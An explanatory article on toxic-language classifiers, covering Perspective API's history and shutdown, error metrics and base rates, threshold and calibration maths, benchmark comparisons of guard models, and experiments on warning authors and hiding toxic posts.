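# Filtering toxic language with classifiers: text written by users and text written by models

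## Toxic language and the classifiers that detect it

Language is toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive people away from a conversation. The definition comes from Perspective API, a free service that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017 to score readers' comments on news sites. It became the usual reference point in research. A toxicity classifier is a model that gives a text a score or label for how toxic it is, or in what way. Websites run these classifiers on users' posts, and chatbot companies run them on both users' messages and the chatbot's replies. A filter then uses the result to block, hide or replace the text, or to pass it to a human moderator.

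### Toxicity and its neighbours

Nieman Lab's *This tool from Google parent Alphabet tries to tackle toxic comments* (2017) reprinted sample comments on climate change from Perspective's launch. A comment containing "If you think differently you're an idiot" scored high, "They are uninformed or ignorant" scored in the middle, and "Climate changes naturally" scored near the bottom. Toxicity is about how a comment is worded, so a false claim made politely gets a low score.

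Hate speech attacks or demeans people because of a group identity such as religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. "People of that faith don't belong in this town" is hate speech, even though it contains no swear words and insults nobody in the conversation. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* gives a similar definition and adds that international law has no universal one. "You're an idiot" is toxic but not hate speech, and this kind of abuse is more common than hate speech. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017) sorted tweets into hate speech, offensive language and neither. According to *Beyond Toxic* (2023), 77.4% of that dataset was offensive and 5.8% was hateful. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) treats hate speech as one form of toxic language. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) call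 the two related but distinct, and warn against assuming that a tool built to detect toxicity will also detect hate speech.

Profanity is a matter of vocabulary, and a sentence can contain a swear word without driving anyone away, as in "That was a damn good goal." Datasets disagree about whether profanity is toxic. According to *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), the guidelines of MuTox, a dataset of labelled speech, list it as a kind of toxicity. The company Surge AI instead asked its annotators to mark whatever they personally found toxic, so swearing alone did not determine the label. Datasets disagree about much more than swearing, and *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) points out that the same sentence can be toxic in one dataset and nontoxic in another.

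A chatbot can give harmful help in polite language. For example, it might write, "Happy to help! To read your flatmate's messages without her noticing, start with her backup settings." The wording is friendly, so a toxicity classifier that gave this reply a low score would be working as designed. This problem matters more for chatbots than for comment sections, because people do not usually go to comment sections for instructions.

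### How people build a classifier

*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) gives an unusually complete account of building a classifier. The classifier detects personal attacks on the discussion pages of English Wikipedia, a narrower category than toxicity, but the same general method is used to build toxicity classifiers. Perspective grew out of the same collaboration between Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation.

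They first drew a random sample of 37,611 comments from 63 million dating from 2004 to 2015. Only 0.9% of the sample were attacks, and a few hundred examples are too few to train a classifier. So they added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking the five comments around each block, and 16.9% of those were attacks. The combined set of 115,737 comments was 11.7% attacks, about thirteen times the proportion on the site.

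At least ten crowd workers then labelled each comment by answering one question, "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" A short test had already removed the least reliable 2% of workers, but those who remained still often disagreed. Their score on Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.45, in line with similar studies.

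The wording of the question given to labellers matters a great deal, because a classifier can only learn what they marked. Perspective's public definition of toxicity, for example, describes a comment that is rude *and* likely to make people leave. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the labelling instructions accepted either one on its own, so Jigsaw trained the model on a broader definition than the one it published.

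The next step is to merge the workers' votes on each comment into one label. The simple method is a majority vote, which labels a comment an attack if seven of ten workers call it one. The alternative is to keep the share, 0.7, which preserves the difference between a comment that everyone condemns and one that divides the workers. Jigsaw used the share in a later public dataset, in which 3 to 10 people rated most comments. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* gives the example of seven votes in ten standing for a 70% likelihood that a reader will find the comment toxic.

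Training means adjusting the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the merged labels as closely as possible. Wulczyn and colleagues trained on three fifths of the comments and kept the rest for tuning and testing. Breaking each comment into short runs of letters worked better than breaking it into words, probably because a misspelt insult still shares most of its letters with the correct spelling. Training on the share of votes also worked better than training on the majority vote, even at predicting the majority. In their best design, a random attack had a 96.6% chance of scoring higher than a random harmless comment, up from 95.9% with the majority vote.

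The trained model gives any new text a score between 0 and 1. If it was trained on the share of workers who called each comment an attack, a score of 0.7 means that about 70% of people are predicted to call the new comment an attack. If it was trained on majority votes, the same score means a 70% probability that most people would. Wulczyn and colleagues compared the model with small panels of workers and found that it did better than the pooled judgement of three. A filter also needs a threshold, the score above which it acts.

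### From word lists to guard models

The oldest filters block or hold any text that contains a word on a list. They need little computing power, and it is easy to see why they flagged a text. But they also flag harmless phrases such as "damn good goal" and miss misspellings such as "idi0t" and insults made up of ordinary words. Research before the Wikipedia study had found that models trained on simple letter and word sequences outperformed hand-made lists.

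Encoders such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, allowed classifiers to take context into account. An encoder turns a text into numbers that represent each word using the words around it. Its developers train it on a huge amount of ordinary text, and then they or others fine-tune it, or train it further, on labelled comments. web.dev's *Client-side AI to combat online toxicity* (2024) shows the output of one such model. "I hate you" scores 0.92 for toxicity and 0.16 for threat. "I hate your garden, and I will kill your plants" also scores 0.92 for toxicity, but 0.82 for threat.

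Perspective moved to a model of this broad family. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) trained it on 38 million labelled records, most of them English. The model reads raw bytes instead of looking words up in a fixed vocabulary, which helps with misspellings, emoji and comments that mix languages. Across twelve languages it did better on average than a multilingual BERT, though slightly worse on English.

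The newest kind of classifier is the guard model, a language model trained to judge whether a prompt (what a user sends) or a response (what the chatbot sends back) breaks a safety policy. Examples include Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. The operator supplies a written policy along with the text, so changing the policy doesn't necessarily require labelling more data. The policy can also forbid harmful help that is politely worded. Hartmann and colleagues see a drawback in this flexibility, because whoever writes the policy prompt now decides what counts as toxic, and people track changes to prompts no more carefully than they tracked changes to models.

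### Counting the errors

Take 100 comments, 10 of them toxic, and a classifier that flags 15.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Acceptable | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The classifier missed four of the 10 toxic comments, so its miss rate is 40%. Its recall, the share of toxic comments that it flags, is therefore 60%. The nine acceptable comments in the flagged column are false alarms. There are 90 acceptable comments in total, so the false alarm rate is 10%. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, which is 6 out of 15, or 40%.

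The false alarm rate and precision are easy to confuse. In this example the classifier wrongly flags only one acceptable comment in ten, and yet most of what it flags is acceptable. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.48

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It is low if either one is low, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 score by flagging everything or almost nothing.

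Accuracy, the share of all texts that a classifier labels correctly, is the most familiar measure but the least useful one here, because most texts are not toxic. The classifier in the table is right 87 times out of 100, while a program that never flagged anything would be right 90 times. In the training set that *Beyond Toxic* describes, 92% of the texts had a toxicity label below 0.5, so the same program would be 92% accurate.

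The gap in accuracy between using a classifier and flagging nothing almost vanishes when toxic texts are even rarer. At the threshold that Wulczyn and colleagues chose, their classifier had a precision and a recall of 0.63 each and a false alarm rate of 0.34%. At those rates, if about 90 of 10,000 Wikipedia comments were attacks, the classifier would catch 57 attacks, miss 33 and wrongly flag 34 harmless comments. Its accuracy would be 99.3%, compared with 99.1% for flagging nothing, and neither figure shows that the classifier missed more than a third of the attacks.

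### Filtering the text or changing the writer

The filters described so far are post-processing filters. They act on text that already exists, in full or in part, and do not change the system that produced it. A website has few other options when the authors are human. It can warn people before they post or ban them afterwards.

Developers of a language model can also filter earlier, by scoring the training data with a classifier and removing what it flags. Mistakes at this stage are hard to undo, because the model is never trained on the missing text. In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering on Perspective, warned that online abuse often targets certain identities, so removing toxic text also removes much of the discussion of those identities. The resulting model may then treat "gay" or "Muslim" as a toxic word.

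Another remedy is to retrain the finished model on examples of acceptable replies, or to reward it for them, so that it writes fewer toxic ones. Developers can also steer the model as it writes. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and steering shifts those probabilities. The 2021 method DExperts uses two helper models, one trained on toxic text and one on non-toxic text, and favours words to which the non-toxic helper gives a higher probability than the toxic one does.

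Retraining requires control of the model, and steering requires access to its word probabilities. A post-processing filter requires only the text, so a company can use one on a chatbot that it rents from somebody else. But the model remains just as likely to write the same thing again, so the classifier has to catch it each time.

### Perspective API, 2017 to 2026

Jigsaw launched Perspective in February 2017, with The New York Times, The Guardian, The Economist and Wikipedia as test partners. Moderators at the Times read every comment before publication, about 11,000 a day, so the paper could open only about a tenth of its articles to comments, according to Google's *When computers learn to swear*. Perspective was trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled comments to score new ones for toxicity. Publishers decided how to use the scores. They could send high-scoring comments to moderators,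 show writers their score as they typed or let readers sort by it. Jigsaw's researchers told Fortune (2017) that they hoped comment sections would feel more like a page of letters to the editor.

Jigsaw (2021) announced that the service was handling 500 million requests a day by February 2021. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports almost two billion uses a day, more than 1,000 partners and 18 languages, though Hartmann and colleagues take 500 million as the peak.

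Researchers also began using Perspective to score text written by language models, a use its makers had not planned. A team at the Allen Institute and the University of Washington built RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings designed to provoke toxic completions from a language model, and scored the completions with Perspective. Vasserman told Tech Brew that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all used this test. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models, also used Perspective because its faults were at least well documented. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) warned that a model trained on online comments may give meaningless scores to generated text that looks quite different.

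Hartmann and colleagues counted 61 papers that evaluated language models with Perspective and 29 that filtered training data with it. They argue that using the same tool for both hides its errors, because the test cannot detect what the filter wrongly removed. Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without assigning version numbers. When other researchers rescored the unchanged prompts in RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%.

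Jigsaw will shut down Perspective on 31 December 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites evolving AI capabilities and lower demand for a standalone tool. Jigsaw stopped taking new requests after February 2026 and is offering no direct help with migration. Staff at Discourse, which makes forum software, now recommend tools based on general language models to customers who used the Perspective plugin. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that later classifiers can be compared against a fixed reference. Perspective's definition of toxicity will persist in Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, which was trained on comments that Jigsaw labelled and released for public competitions.

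## From a toxicity score to a decision to remove text

A toxicity filter removes texts that score above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more toxic texts but also removes more acceptable ones. An operator can also set two thresholds, so that the filter removes the highest-scoring texts and sends those in the middle to a human moderator.

Small changes in the threshold can have large effects. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) at the AI company DeepMind used Perspective to filter C4, a collection of web pages for training language models. Only 0.6% of the documents scored 0.5 or higher, but a threshold of 0.2 removed 15% of the collection, 0.1 removed 43%, and 0.05 removed 78%.

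If a score measures the wrong thing, no threshold will make it accurate. Hartmann and colleagues cite a comparison between Perspective's scores and human judgements of political incivility in congressional tweets, in which F1 was at most 0.33 at any threshold. They also found that researchers who used Perspective usually chose a threshold separately for each study and often did not report it.

### Precision depends on the base rate

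The base rate is the share of all texts in a given place that are toxic. Call it b, and suppose that a filter has recall r and false alarm rate f. Of all the texts, a share r × b are toxic and flagged, and a share f × (1 − b) are acceptable and flagged. Precision is the toxic part of everything flagged:

precision = r × b ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b))

A hypothetical filter with 80% recall and a 2% false alarm rate runs on a million texts in each of two places. In one place 1% of the texts are toxic, and in the other 7% are, which is roughly the rate in ToxicChat, a collection of real prompts to a chatbot.

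| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic texts | 10,000 | 70,000 |
| Toxic texts flagged | 8,000 | 56,000 |
| Acceptable texts | 990,000 | 930,000 |
| Acceptable texts flagged | 19,800 | 18,600 |
| Precision | 29% | 75% |

The number of false alarms is nearly the same in both places. Precision is higher in the second because it has seven times as many toxic texts.

The same result is easier to work with as odds. Flagging multiplies the odds that a text is toxic by r ÷ f, which here is 40. At a 1% base rate, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to 40 to 99, so 29% of flagged texts are toxic. For half of them to be toxic, r ÷ f would have to be 99, which at 80% recall requires a false alarm rate of about 0.8%.

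A filter's precision can therefore fall when a developer makes a chatbot less toxic, even if the filter stays the same. Welbl and colleagues asked people to judge texts that Perspective had scored above 0.75. When the texts came from strongly detoxified models, the raters found most of them acceptable. A lower base rate of toxic text would be enough to produce this result, but it may not be the whole explanation, because mentions of identity groups were unusually common among the false alarms.

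### Choosing the threshold

Suppose that a text has probability p of being toxic. Let A be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If the filter removes the text, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × A. If it leaves the text up, the expected cost is p × M. Removal is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × A, which rearranges to:

p > A ÷ (A + M)

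The right-hand side is the threshold that minimizes expected loss. It depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so an operator doesn't need to assign a value to either one.

The operator of a forum for adults might think that wrongly deleting a post is three times as bad as leaving a toxic one up, since readers can still report the toxic one. The forum should then remove posts whose probability of being toxic is above 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75. The operator of a messaging service for children might think a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 0.1. A message with a 40% probability of being toxic should stay up on the forum, where the expected harm is 0.4 from leaving it and 1.8 from removing it. The children's service should remove the same message, because the expected harm there is 3.6 from leaving it and 0.6 from removing it. Using 0.5 as a default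 threshold amounts to deciding that the two errors are equally bad.

The same calculation can include human review. Suppose a review counts as a loss of 0.3 on the same scale and moderators always decide correctly. To minimize its expected loss, the forum should leave a post up if p is below 0.3, remove it if p is above 0.9, and send everything in between to a moderator.

The base rate does not appear in the threshold formula because p already accounts for it. This is true only if, for the texts the filter screens, the classifier's score equals the probability that a text is toxic.

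### What a score of 0.7 means

A classifier is calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often texts are toxic. For example, 70% of the texts it gives a 0.7 probability of being toxic should be toxic. Calibration is separate from how well the classifier ranks texts, because halving every score would ruin the calibration without changing the ranking.

Expected calibration error is the usual measure of how closely a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. Researchers group the classifier's verdicts by confidence and, within each group, compare the average confidence with the share of verdicts that were correct. The error is the average gap, weighted by group size. An error of 0.1 means that confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average.

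Hartmann and colleagues, citing Jigsaw's documentation, say that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores to a dataset that was half toxic. If so, a score of 0.7 means that a text has a 70% chance of being toxic in a place where half of all texts are toxic, and very few comment sections have that much toxic text.

Bayes' rule converts the score for another base rate. In the half-toxic dataset the odds start at 1 to 1, and a score of 0.7 moves them to 7 to 3. Such a score must therefore be 7 ÷ 3, or about 2.33, times as common among toxic texts as among acceptable ones. On a site where 1% of texts are toxic, the odds start at 1 to 99, and multiplying by 2.33 gives about 0.024 to 1. The probability is 2.3%. For any score s and base rate b, the formula is:

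probability = s × b ÷ (s × b + (1 − s) × (1 − b))

On the same site, a text that scores 0.9 has an 8% probability of being toxic, and one that scores 0.99 has a 50% probability. The forum that wanted to remove posts with at least a 75% probability of being toxic would have to set its Perspective threshold at about 0.997. Even the children's service, whose cutoff is a cautious 10%, would need a threshold of 0.92. These figures assume that toxic and acceptable texts on the site each score like their counterparts in Jigsaw's dataset.

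Welbl and colleagues nevertheless called Perspective's scores calibrated. They meant that a score is the probability that a text is toxic, not a measure of severity, so a text at 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than one at 0.5 but not necessarily more severe. Both descriptions can be right, because calibration depends on the collection of texts. Scores that are accurate for a collection in which half the texts are toxic will be far too high on a site where toxicity is rare. Welbl and colleagues also found that people more often called a text toxic as its score rose, but that would happen under either description.

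Some newer classifiers also assume that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. LLaDA-Guard, a guard model from *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026), estimates how probable a text's wording would be if the text were unsafe, and how probable if it were safe. Its score is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. Lek and colleagues assume an even split when they convert this score to a probability that the text is unsafe. An operator who knows the base rate of unsafe text can correct the score by adding the logarithm of the base rate's odds, which is −4.6 at 1%. Lek and colleagues tested all their guards at a probability threshold of 0.5, partly because operators often don't know the real ratio.

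LLaDA-Guard's average calibration error was 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. It also made fewer mistakes with more than 90% confidence. Such mistakes are especially damaging in a filter that sends only uncertain cases to people, because no one will review them.

### Thirteen models on the same texts

Most evaluations report one accuracy or F1 figure per benchmark, so readers can't tell whether a model flags too much or too little. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) measured the two errors separately for thirteen models, using about 200 texts from each of seven existing benchmarks, half of them harmful and half benign. If all the texts had been harmful, a model that flagged everything would have scored well.

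"Harmful" here is broader than "toxic". ToxiGen contains statements about social groups, and ToxiChat (not the same as ToxicChat) contains offensive and inoffensive dialogue from Reddit. BeaverTails pairs prompts with responses and covers 14 kinds of harm. WildGuard and Aegis contain harmful requests to chatbots, some of them disguised. XSTest mixes dangerous prompts with harmless ones that look dangerous, and Ethics describes morally acceptable and unacceptable actions.

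The main comparison covers six small, open, general-purpose language models that were no longer new. Hu told each model to answer A to flag the text or B to leave it, and to state its confidence. Hu used the probability the model assigned to its chosen letter as a second measure of confidence.

| Model | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Calibration error | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
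| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.169 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.194 | 0.051 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.198 | 0.035 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.125 | 0.048 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 | 0.118 |

Llama-3.1-8B flagged nearly everything, including a sentence about how hard and freeing it had been to come out to one's parents. OLMo-2-7B made the opposite error and passed the statement "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which contains no slur. OpenAI's newer gpt-5.4-mini, which Hu ran for reference, had a false alarm rate of 9.7% and missed 19.4% of harmful texts.

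These profiles depend partly on the prompt. Hu swapped the letters, so that A meant "leave it" and B meant "flag it", and reran four models on three benchmarks. In four of the twelve cases the main type of error reversed. OLMo-2-7B had missed 80% of the immoral actions in Ethics and wrongly flagged 3% of the acceptable ones. After the swap it missed 2% and wrongly flagged 73%. Rewording the instructions without swapping the letters reversed the main type of error in only one case.

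All six models were overconfident. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing the logarithm of a verdict's odds by a constant, called the temperature. The researcher chooses the temperature to fit a set of labelled texts. A temperature above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5. With a temperature of 5, for example, 0.99 becomes 0.71. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, and they cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

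Temperature scaling moves no probability across 0.5, so every verdict at that threshold stays the same. OLMo-2-7B's calibration error fell to 0.048, but the model still missed more than half of the harmful texts. Temperature scaling also doesn't adjust for the base rate. Hu fitted the temperatures on a set of texts of which half were harmful, so the corrected probabilities hold for that mixture. A site where harm is rare would still need the conversion by Bayes' rule.

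Hu then asked which model would be cheapest to use, given a base rate b and a miss that costs k times as much as a false alarm:

cost per text = (1 − b) × false alarm rate + b × k × miss rate

Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest average loss from misses and false alarms in most conditions. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest when at most 5% of texts were harmful, because it raises so few false alarms. But using no filter can give a lower loss than any of the models. If 1% of texts are harmful and both kinds of error count equally, the average loss per text is about 0.10 with OLMo-2-7B and 0.01 with nothing flagged. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the figures are 0.15 and 0.10. To be worth using where harmful text is this rare, these models would need a much higher threshold than the one implied by choosing the likelier letter.

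Hu also ran four guard models on the same texts, leaving out Ethics because guards are not meant to judge everyday morality.

| Model | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six general models | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |

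The guards raised fewer false alarms and were better calibrated than the average general model. Llama-3.1-8B raised the general models' average false alarm rate considerably, and without it the rate would be about 23%. On these six benchmarks, the best general model, Qwen2.5-32B, had a false alarm rate of about 20% and a miss rate of 9%. WildGuard raised fewer false alarms than Qwen2.5-32B but had slightly more misses. WildGuard and Aegis also had an advantage because their training data overlapped with the benchmarks of the same names. ShieldGemma's miss rate was high partly because its policy covers only four categories of harm.

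### Sending uncertain cases to people

A filter can act alone when the classifier is confident and pass the remaining texts to a human reviewer. This helps only if the classifier's mistakes are concentrated among its least confident verdicts. Hu tested this by setting aside the least confident half of each model's verdicts and measuring the error rate on the rest. Setting aside a random half would leave the error rate unchanged on average.

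For Qwen2.5-32B, the error rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4%. Of 136 errors in 1,000 texts, 114 would go to reviewers and 22 would go undetected. OLMo-2-7B improved only from 32.2% to 24.7%, because it was confident in many of its errors. Llama-3.1-8B still got a third of its most confident classifications wrong.

A large website can't review half of its texts. With a fifth of the texts set aside for review, Qwen2.5-32B's error rate was 7.3%, so the first texts that reviewers see are the most useful ones. OLMo-2-7B's error rate was 29.0%, hardly better than with no review. Temperature scaling can't improve these results, because it doesn't change how the texts rank by confidence. The models' stated confidence, on a scale from 1 to 10, was better calibrated than the letter probabilities but worse at picking out errors. An operator with access to both might therefore use stated confidence to set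 a threshold and letter probabilities to choose what to review.

Hu's error rates cover only the texts that the model handles alone. Reviewers make mistakes too, and they often disagree about toxicity. Welbl and colleagues had people rate the standard model's texts, and the raters' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49. Wikipedia's labellers had scored 0.45 on the same measure.

### A guard that over-blocks in one test and misses in another

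ShieldGemma performed very differently in another large comparison, *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 guard models on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. The unsafe prompts came from S-Eval, a collection which covers nine categories of risk and includes prompts disguised with ten kinds of attack. Four reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, responded to the prompts. Three larger models then labelled every prompt, piece of reasoning and answer by majority vote. Just under half of the answers were unsafe.

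The guards' average F1 was 76% on prompts, 71% on final answers and 66% on the reasoning in between. PolyGuard-8B was the most balanced on prompts, with a miss rate of 9.6% and a false alarm rate of 9.1%. Its precision was 92% when slightly more than half of the prompts were unsafe. If only 1% were unsafe, the same error rates would give a precision of 9%.

In this test, ShieldGemma had a much higher false alarm rate than miss rate on prompts, reasoning and answers. Wu and colleagues say it severely over-blocks. In Hu's test, however, the same 9B model wrongly flagged 3.8% of benign texts and missed half of the harmful ones.

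The difference in base rates can't explain this, because neither error rate depends on how common harmful texts are. ShieldGemma's narrow policy can't explain it either. The policy leaves out bad financial advice and threats to privacy, which are among Wu and colleagues' nine categories, and these gaps lead to misses.

The texts could be part of the reason. Wu and colleagues included Chinese, long passages of reasoning and requests in code, none of which resembles Hu's short English texts. A guard may well flag text because it is unlike the guard's training data.

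The most likely explanation is how the researchers prompted the guard or read its output. ShieldGemma answers "yes" or "no" to whether a text breaks a policy, and a change in the template or in the handling of that answer could push most verdicts toward one answer. Hu's experiment with swapped letters shows how large such an effect can be. Wu and colleagues' results also show signs of a problem. The 9B model's F1 was 60% on prompts and 58% on answers, while flagging everything would have scored about 70% and 62%. On the prompts in code and the texts that followed from them, the 2B and 9B models had identical scores to two decimal places in every comparison, which is very unlikely unless both gave almost every text the same verdict.

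Two further studies support Hu. Lek and colleagues found that the 2B and 27B versions accepted about 98% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, but both had an average F1 of only about 35% at a threshold of 0.5. The 2B model still ranked texts fairly well, with an average precision of 77% across all possible thresholds, so a lower threshold would have caught much more harmful text.

In *EXPGUARD*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the 9B model on prompts about finance, medicine and law, where technical terms can hide a harmful request. At its default threshold, the model missed 89.6% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the safe ones. When they lowered the threshold until it wrongly flagged 5% of the safe prompts, it caught 55% of the harmful ones. An operator who judged the model only at its default threshold would badly underestimate how many harmful prompts it can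 catch.

### What a strict limit on false alarms costs

A guard's results at its default threshold depend both on how well it separates harmful from safe texts and on how cautiously its developers set the threshold. Choi and colleagues therefore also set every guard's threshold so that it wrongly flagged exactly 1% or 5% of safe texts, and then measured recall. The table gives averages over five public collections of prompts. ExpGuard is the researchers' own guard, and the "defensive" version of Aegis-Guard classifies borderline texts as unsafe.

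| Guard | False alarm rate by default | Recall by default | Recall at 5% false alarms | Recall at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 14.8% | 90% | 78% | 58% |
| WildGuard | 17.6% | 91% | 67% | 45% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5.6% | 68% | 68% | 48% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 9.4% | 65% | 61% | 35% |
| Aegis-Guard (defensive) | 27.9% | 88% | 53% | 23% |

By default, WildGuard catches many more harmful prompts than Llama Guard 3, but it catches slightly fewer when both are held to a 1% false alarm rate. Its default lead therefore comes from flagging more prompts overall. Results also vary widely between collections. At the 1% rate, WildGuard's recall was 91% on XSTest but under 5% on the Aegis prompts. By default, it wrongly flagged 41% of the safe Aegis prompts. Chatbots' responses were harder to judge, and no guard's average recall on them was above 32% at the 1% rate.

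Of the five collections, ToxicChat is the closest to toxic language in ordinary use. On it, ExpGuard caught 81.5% of toxic prompts at a 5% false alarm rate and 54.4% at a 1% rate. If these rates held for a million texts of which 1% were toxic, the 5% limit would catch 8,150 toxic texts and wrongly flag 49,500 acceptable ones, while the 1% limit would catch 5,440 and wrongly flag 9,900. The 1% limit would therefore avoid about 15 false alarms for each additional toxic text it missed. The forum from the earlier example should choose the 1% limit, and so should the children's service, which counted one miss as nine false alarms. If 7% of the texts were toxic, the 1% limit would avoid only about two false alarms per additional miss, so the children's service should switch to the 5% limit, while the forum should keep the 1% limit.

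An operator can limit false alarms to 1% of acceptable texts without knowing the base rate of toxicity, by scoring a sample of acceptable texts and setting the threshold so that 1% of them score above it. The sample has to be large, because in a small one a couple of oddly scored texts can shift the threshold and therefore the recall. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, so a 1% limit allows only two false alarms, whereas a sample of 10,000 acceptable texts allows 100. Where toxicity is rare, a sample of that size is easy to collect, since nearly every text is acceptable and moderators need to check only the highest-scoring ones.

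## Filtering what people post

Suppose someone answers a neighbour's post about a new cycle lane with "Whoever approved this is a moron." The platform can score the comment before anyone else reads it. Perspective took about a tenth of a second to return a score. But Hartmann and colleagues point out that it processed only the first 501 characters, so an insult at the end of a long post did not affect the score.

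If the score is low, the platform publishes the comment immediately. If the score is high, the platform can hold the comment for a moderator, or warn the author and let them decide whether to post it. If a reader reports the comment after publication, or a classifier scores it again, the platform can hide it, demote it (show it lower down or to fewer people) or delete it. A moderator may check the decision, and the author may appeal.

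| Action | Cost to the author | Cost to readers |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the comment for a moderator | A delay, even if the comment is acceptable | A slower conversation |
| Warning the author before posting | A few seconds and perhaps some irritation | Abuse that the author posts anyway |
| Publishing and waiting for reports | None | Abuse that stays up until somebody reports it |
| Hiding or demoting | A smaller audience, often without notice | Acceptable comments that they never come across |
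| Deleting | The comment, and sometimes the right to post for a while | Acceptable comments that nobody can see |
| Hearing an appeal | Effort, and a wait while the comment stays down | Acceptable comments that return too late to matter |

### Warning the author

Twitter, now X, tested warnings in early 2021. Over six weeks, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, enrolled 219,052 users who had written a reply in English that the company's classifier scored as offensive. Half saw a message that displayed their draft and let them edit it, delete it or send it unchanged, while the rest saw no message. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time.

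Before the test, annotators reviewed 1,929 replies that would have triggered a warning and judged 95% of them toxic.

After a warning, users sent 69% of their replies unchanged, edited 22% and cancelled 9%. In a sample of 100 edited replies, only 37 became less offensive and three became more so, while 18 merely disguised a swear word with asterisks or other symbols. About 17% of warnings led the user to cancel the reply or tone it down.

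Offensive replies fell by 6.4%, from 6.2 per user to 5.8, and the total number of replies did not change significantly. The drop is much smaller than 17% because users received only about two warnings each, and Twitter never showed anyone more than two a day. The classifier was also used to count offensive replies, so it may have missed some disguised swear words and counted those replies as improvements.

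The warnings also had some effect on later behaviour. Among the warned users, 13% fewer wrote a fifth offensive reply. But users cancelled 11% of replies at their first warning and a smaller share at each later one. A platform that used the same message for years might therefore see less benefit than Twitter did in six weeks.

### Hiding a comment from readers

When platforms hide or demote a comment, they usually don't tell its author, who can still see it as normal. Any change in behaviour should therefore come mainly from the people who no longer read it.

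Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, studied filtering without the platforms' help. They recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, to install a browser extension that recorded their activity on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension hid toxic text from a randomly chosen group for six weeks. It used Detoxify, the open classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, with a threshold of 0.3. It hid 7% of the posts, comments and replies that would have appeared, and the average toxicity of what that group saw fell by 73%.

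The group with the filter spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a drop of 9%. They saw 27% fewer advertisements there and 6% fewer on Twitter. They also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly social media such as Reddit. The toxicity of their own posts and comments fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, although the extension never hid anything they wrote.

A platform that hid this much would therefore be more pleasant but have less advertising to sell. Hartmann and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence against Perspective's definition of toxicity, which assumes that toxic comments drive people away. But people may click on things they would rather not have seen. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. They also found some evidence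 that people wanted more money to read hateful posts again than neutral ones.

The threshold of 0.3 was low, so the extension hid many items that most annotators would have accepted. Some of the drop in activity may have come from people missing posts they would have enjoyed.

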